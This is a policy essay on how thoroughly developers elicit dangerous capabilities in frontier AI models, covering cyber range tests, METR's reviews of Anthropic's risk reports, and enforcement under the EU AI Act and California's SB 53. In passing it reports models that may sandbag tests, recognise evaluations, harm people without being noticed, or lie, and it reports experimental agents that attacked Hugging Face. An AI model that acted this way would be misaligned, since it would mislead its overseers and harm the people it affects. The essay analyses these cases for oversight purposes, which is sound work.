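| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which also reports that one run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

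Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded on 78% of attempts would succeed on all twelve only about one time in twenty. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13, which was long enough to demonstrate the ability but would have been far too short to rule it out.

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The extra access is a reason to treat the times and costs with caution, since an attacker without it would have more work to do.

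The error is a weaker reason to doubt the rating. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This fits the second route to "Critical" better than the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network rather than many real systems. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating for both models.

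"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so further elicitation could not have raised the rating. The argument that elicitation now matters less is correct on the narrow question of which level of safeguards OpenAI owed the public.

### What does a developer still need to find out?

A precautionary decision covers only one threshold for one model. Anthropic still had to rule out the need for level 4 safeguards for Opus 4. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the level 3 protections because it judged them unnecessary. In either case, under-elicitation could have led Anthropic to miss a dangerous capability. OpenAI's two remaining rule-out claims for GPT-6 Astra, in biology and AI research, carried the same risk.

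To design safeguards that work, developers also need to know how capable a model is. Suppose a company monitors for attacks and, after each failed attempt, has a 50% chance of banning the account before it can try again. An attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the account is banned. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban, and if it succeeds on 30%, the chance is about 46%. If the model almost never fails, the ban is nearly useless because the attacker seldom needs a second attempt. A company that measured 10% when the true figure was close to 100% would have chosen the wrong safeguard, even if it had put the model in the right category.

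AISI's results show how quickly the real figure can change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in three of ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a much better defended network every time. A developer still relying in November on monitoring designed for April's success rate would have had little protection.

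Testers will also need new tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model has also achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. A test that a model always passes can't show whether its successor is better, or whether new scaffolding has made the same model more dangerous.

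Models still fail many of the challenges in some hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Elicitation still affects what a developer learns from this test, because a failure on an Elite challenge could reflect either a limit of the model or a poor set-up.

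### A survey of sixteen staff

There are fewer such reserves for tests of whether AI can automate AI research. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated. According to METR's review of that month's Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

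Anthropic could have tested this elicitation question by improving the scaffolding and measuring the result, but it asked its staff to predict the result instead. METR doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had not spent much time with. People often misjudge how much AI helps even with their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

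The survey's design made its result even less informative. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR wanted an option for a chance below 1%, or a space where people could write any percentage.

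Five employees gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend such an answer in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no", and it expected the company to correct the report.

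The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out. It labelled the table containing the key question as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The public could read a summary of the results but not the questions. Anthropic showed METR the questions, details of the follow-ups, some results from its internal monitoring and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes. METR found that this private material made the conclusion more plausible but did not establish it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

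METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That public use was, in effect, a great deal of elicitation, so more work by Anthropic would probably not have changed the verdict. But much of this evidence became available only after release, too late for a developer to use it in deciding whether a release is safe.

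METR also thought that Anthropic's question about full automation was too narrow. If AI took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis, progress might speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction. Better elicitation would have given a more reliable answer about full automation, but it would not have shown whether partial automation was dangerous.

Other substitutes for tests also have problems. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they produced. One set of assumptions gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, but AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write without it. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about the speed and value of work separately, because people can finish tasks faster without producing much more that their team needs.

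### Could a model be hiding what it can do?

METR's next review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in its August report. Anthropic began its argument by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed and that its models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

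In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

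This review was lighter than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, it received an unredacted copy, including five passages removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. Its non-public examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic again had a veto, and again redacted nothing from the review itself.

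More elicitation could have changed the answer here. If the main reason for calling a model safe is that it can't do much harm unnoticed, the conclusion depends on how thoroughly its capabilities were tested. Since the model may be deliberately underperforming, fine-tuning it on covert tasks before a new test would give stronger evidence than another round of prompting. A higher score would remove the main reason for thinking that misalignment would do little damage, though it would not prove that the model was misaligned.

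### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

In November, METR published two documents on automated research. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

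The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

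If testers miss the same amount of ability in every model, each score is too low but the growth rate is still correct, whereas missing more in some models than in others makes the growth rate wrong too. Suppose three successive models improve steadily, with true scores of 100, 110 and 120. If poor elicitation lowers only the second score, to 106, the gains appear to be 6 and then 14, and progress seems to have more than doubled in speed.

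METR considered a problem of this kind when its estimate fell to 1.4 after it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies' models might be more closely tuned to benchmarks. If weak elicitation had lowered the early figures, retesting old models with current methods would reduce the estimated acceleration. Saturation could instead have made the estimate too low by hiding some of the newest models' gains. More elicitation could have moved the estimate in either direction, but it could not have shown how benchmark scores relate to real research.

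Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Readers can check the reasoning about the index, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

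In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording had given a more reassuring impression. It wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic could have described the acceleration as "roughly two" without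 running another test, and that would have been more informative.

### A threshold met on expected progress

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

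METR's Ajeya Cotra had gone further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra as writing that, on a reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed". Outsiders can't easily decide between these two accounts. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, but Anthropic redacted the details.

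Further elicitation would not have changed Anthropic's decision, because the company was acting on a forecast about the current model's successor. A low score for the current model could not have refuted that forecast, and a high score would only have given Anthropic a second reason for the same decision. Acting on a forecast also avoided the main weakness of the February survey, since Anthropic no longer had to show that its current tests could detect the danger.

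The timing is harder to defend. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised this up to four months late. Some Risk Reports require outside review once a model crosses the threshold, but METR reviewed the August report anyway, so the delay probably did little harm this time.

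## Can the law make developers deliver the effort they promise?

When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had run some tests without basic techniques, no AI law in force allowed a regulator to penalise it. Regulators in the European Union and California have since gained such powers, but there is no public sign that either has used them to penalise weak elicitation. The EU measures developers' tests against an outside standard, while California requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

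### The EU's standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how they can do so. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and give the model the kind of tools it will have in normal use.

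The chapter defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice (the methods that developers generally accept). Companies therefore can't lower the standard simply by all giving up a method. But the chapter mentions fine-tuning only as an example of an elicitation method. The glossary makes any list that follows "including" a minimum, whereas the list of elicitation methods follows "such as".

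The Code also covers the resources behind the tests:

| Resource | What testers should have |
|---|---|
| Staff | Technical skill and subject knowledge, shown for example by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field |
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal workings and a helpful-only version |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Engineering | Enough to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower scores artificially |
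| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with "at least 20 business days" as an example |

Samwald and colleagues call 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allows much less should have a reason. METR had about half the 20 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Companies that sign must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time, access and other resources, with two exceptions. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. That comparison relies partly on quick benchmarks, so poor elicitation could lower a model's score and let the company skip the outside test that would have exposed the problem.

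After release, companies must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This is more generous to evaluators than the contract terms OpenAI has published.

### What the regulator sees

Each company that signs must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The report must describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities and what resources they had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Public reports rarely give this much detail.

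The public receives at most a summary. Outsiders can compare published reports with the standard, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did for eight developers, but they can use only what each company chose to disclose.

The AI Office may also have to wait for a company's full report. The report is normally due by the release date, but a company can submit it up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must submit an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but this report doesn't have to describe the elicitation. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the office learns how the company tested it.

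The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, but does not specify its size. A company must update its report if new tools, more inference compute or better test methods seriously undermine its conclusions.

### Who signed, and what can the Commission do?

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These are five of the seven companies whose own frameworks addressed elicitation in December 2025. The other two, Meta and G42, are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted a standard for elicitation that its own framework lacked.

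Signing the Code is voluntary, because the binding duties are in the AI Act. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and falling short of it doesn't automatically break the law.

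Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects those discussions to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

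### California's rule: follow your own framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In a passage that METR quotes, it requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The state can use this rule to make a company fine-tune models before testing only if the company promised to do so in its framework.

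Companies must also publish the results of their risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps they took to follow the framework. A system card can meet this requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but system cards often leave out details of elicitation, as in the earlier examples.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

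The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This makes the rule more useful against lying about effort than against making too little effort. A company would have trouble using the exemption if it claimed to have done fine-tuning it knew it had skipped, but would have a better chance if it tested poorly and sincerely believed its model was safe.

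New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Illinois has a similar law and will add annual independent audits from 2028. One draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the final law does not. An auditor who can read a company's testing records could find a skipped test without waiting for an employee to report it. But such an audit would only check whether the company kept its promises, so it can't make up for weak promises.

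### Example: a developer skips the fine-tuning

Suppose a company promises in its framework to fine-tune every new model for the dangerous task before testing it. With a launch approaching, it skips this step for one model and reports only that it used "appropriate elicitation".

In California, the difficulty in enforcing these promises is finding out whether a developer kept them. Outsiders can test the released model, but its answers don't show what the company did before release. An employee could report a broken promise, and the law protects staff who do so. The Attorney General could also demand records.

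The case would then be fairly simple to prove. The state would have to show that the promise covered this model and that the company broke it. It shouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that fine-tuning would have raised its score, though both could affect the size of the penalty.

The outcome depends on how the promise is worded. If the framework used OpenAI's current wording, a company that kept its weights private could say it had never promised the step. Under Anthropic's current wording, the state would have to argue that the remaining work fell short of "significant effort".

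In the EU, it should be easier to find out whether a company delivered the elicitation effort it promised, because the company has to describe its elicitation to the AI Office. Employees can also use a secure reporting tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the Commission would have to show that adequate testing required fine-tuning, and that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently.

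The company could reply that attackers can't fine-tune a model whose weights it keeps private. It would have some control over this argument, because it writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers count. The Commission might have a stronger case that the company failed to guard against sandbagging, since that duty applies whoever the attackers are and fine-tuning is one of the few ways to check for it.

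The Commission could also run its own tests. A score much higher than the company's would be good evidence of under-elicitation, although the company could argue that the Commission's better methods were not available when it tested the model.

### Example: a developer tests an earlier version

A dispute over Google's Gemini shows how hard such a case could be. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini more time to reason. Gallagher, whose essay draws on investigations by the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

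When the Midas Project asked about this, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

The jump in the public score was a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that Google used a new model, because longer reasoning can also raise scores. To establish a breach, a regulator would need to know which model was running and what the further evaluations covered, and both facts are in Google's internal records.

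The EU Code lets a company reuse results that are still appropriate, so testing an earlier version is not a breach in itself. The AI Office can ask how scores differ between versions. It would then have to show that the later training had changed the model enough to make the old results unreliable.

### What have complaints and investigations been about?

None of the main public complaints and investigations so far is mainly about elicitation. The closest is the Midas Project's first allegation under SB 53, about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking but had not applied safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

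The complaint was about safeguards, but OpenAI's defence depended on its claim to have ruled out the model's ability to work independently. If weak elicitation had hidden that ability, the defence would fail even on OpenAI's own reading. Gallagher adds that OpenAI had said it lacked a robust way to test for this ability.

In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. In its new legal framework, OpenAI had promised to give each model a risk tier in four areas, but it had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Three violations could cost it at most $3 million. The dispute is about what OpenAI published, so it would remain even if the testing had been excellent.

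California sued OpenAI in November after the company's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of testing models without enough safeguards and monitoring. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

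The case could still affect elicitation. The state criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments, which is a normal part of elicitation. A court could penalise poor containment without discouraging such tests, but a developer worried about lawsuits might run fewer of them. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, getting the records of a skipped test could also take a long time.

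The Commission's first case may also be about containment. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

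### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Gallagher argues that rules become weaker when companies write the ones they must follow. A 2025 case at xAI shows why a company might prefer vague rules. xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, it released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a coding model, but because the rule set a numerical limit, anyone could compare it with the model's result.

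If SB 53 had made promises vaguer, the change should show in frameworks written after it took effect:

| Company | Elicitation promise before 2026 | Promise during 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests without safety training, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | "Significant effort" | Much vaguer |
| OpenAI | Best available scaffolding and highest-capability settings, with fine-tuning in some cases | Same framework kept, with a separate legal one that doesn't mention fine-tuning in its account of risk assessment | Less detail in the legal document |
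| Google | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other additions | Inference compute added to the list | Slightly more specific |

The comparison somewhat supports the argument, but three companies are too few to settle it, and the trend began before the law. Anthropic dropped its 1% figure almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53, and OpenAI made its fine-tuning promise conditional five months before the signing.

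Anthropic also had other reasons. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a company under that pressure has less reason to search hard for capabilities, whether or not its promises are legally binding.

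Anthropic and OpenAI can keep detailed promises in one document and offer regulators another. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while its newer framework covers specific legal duties.

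Moving promises out of their legal frameworks may not protect companies completely. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to claims made elsewhere, such as in a system card. In its lawsuit, the state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. If courts accept such arguments, companies will gain less by moving promises, but they will have more reason to keep every promise vague.

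The EU's approach reduces this incentive, because a company can't weaken the Code's standard by writing a thinner framework. But what counts as "state-of-the-art" elicitation is debatable. Gallagher wants an independent body to write detailed standards, as one does in accounting, and acknowledges the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write good standards.

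A requirement to publish figures, such as the number of attempts and the token cap, would be easier to keep up to date than a list of required methods, because testers can report these figures whatever techniques they use.
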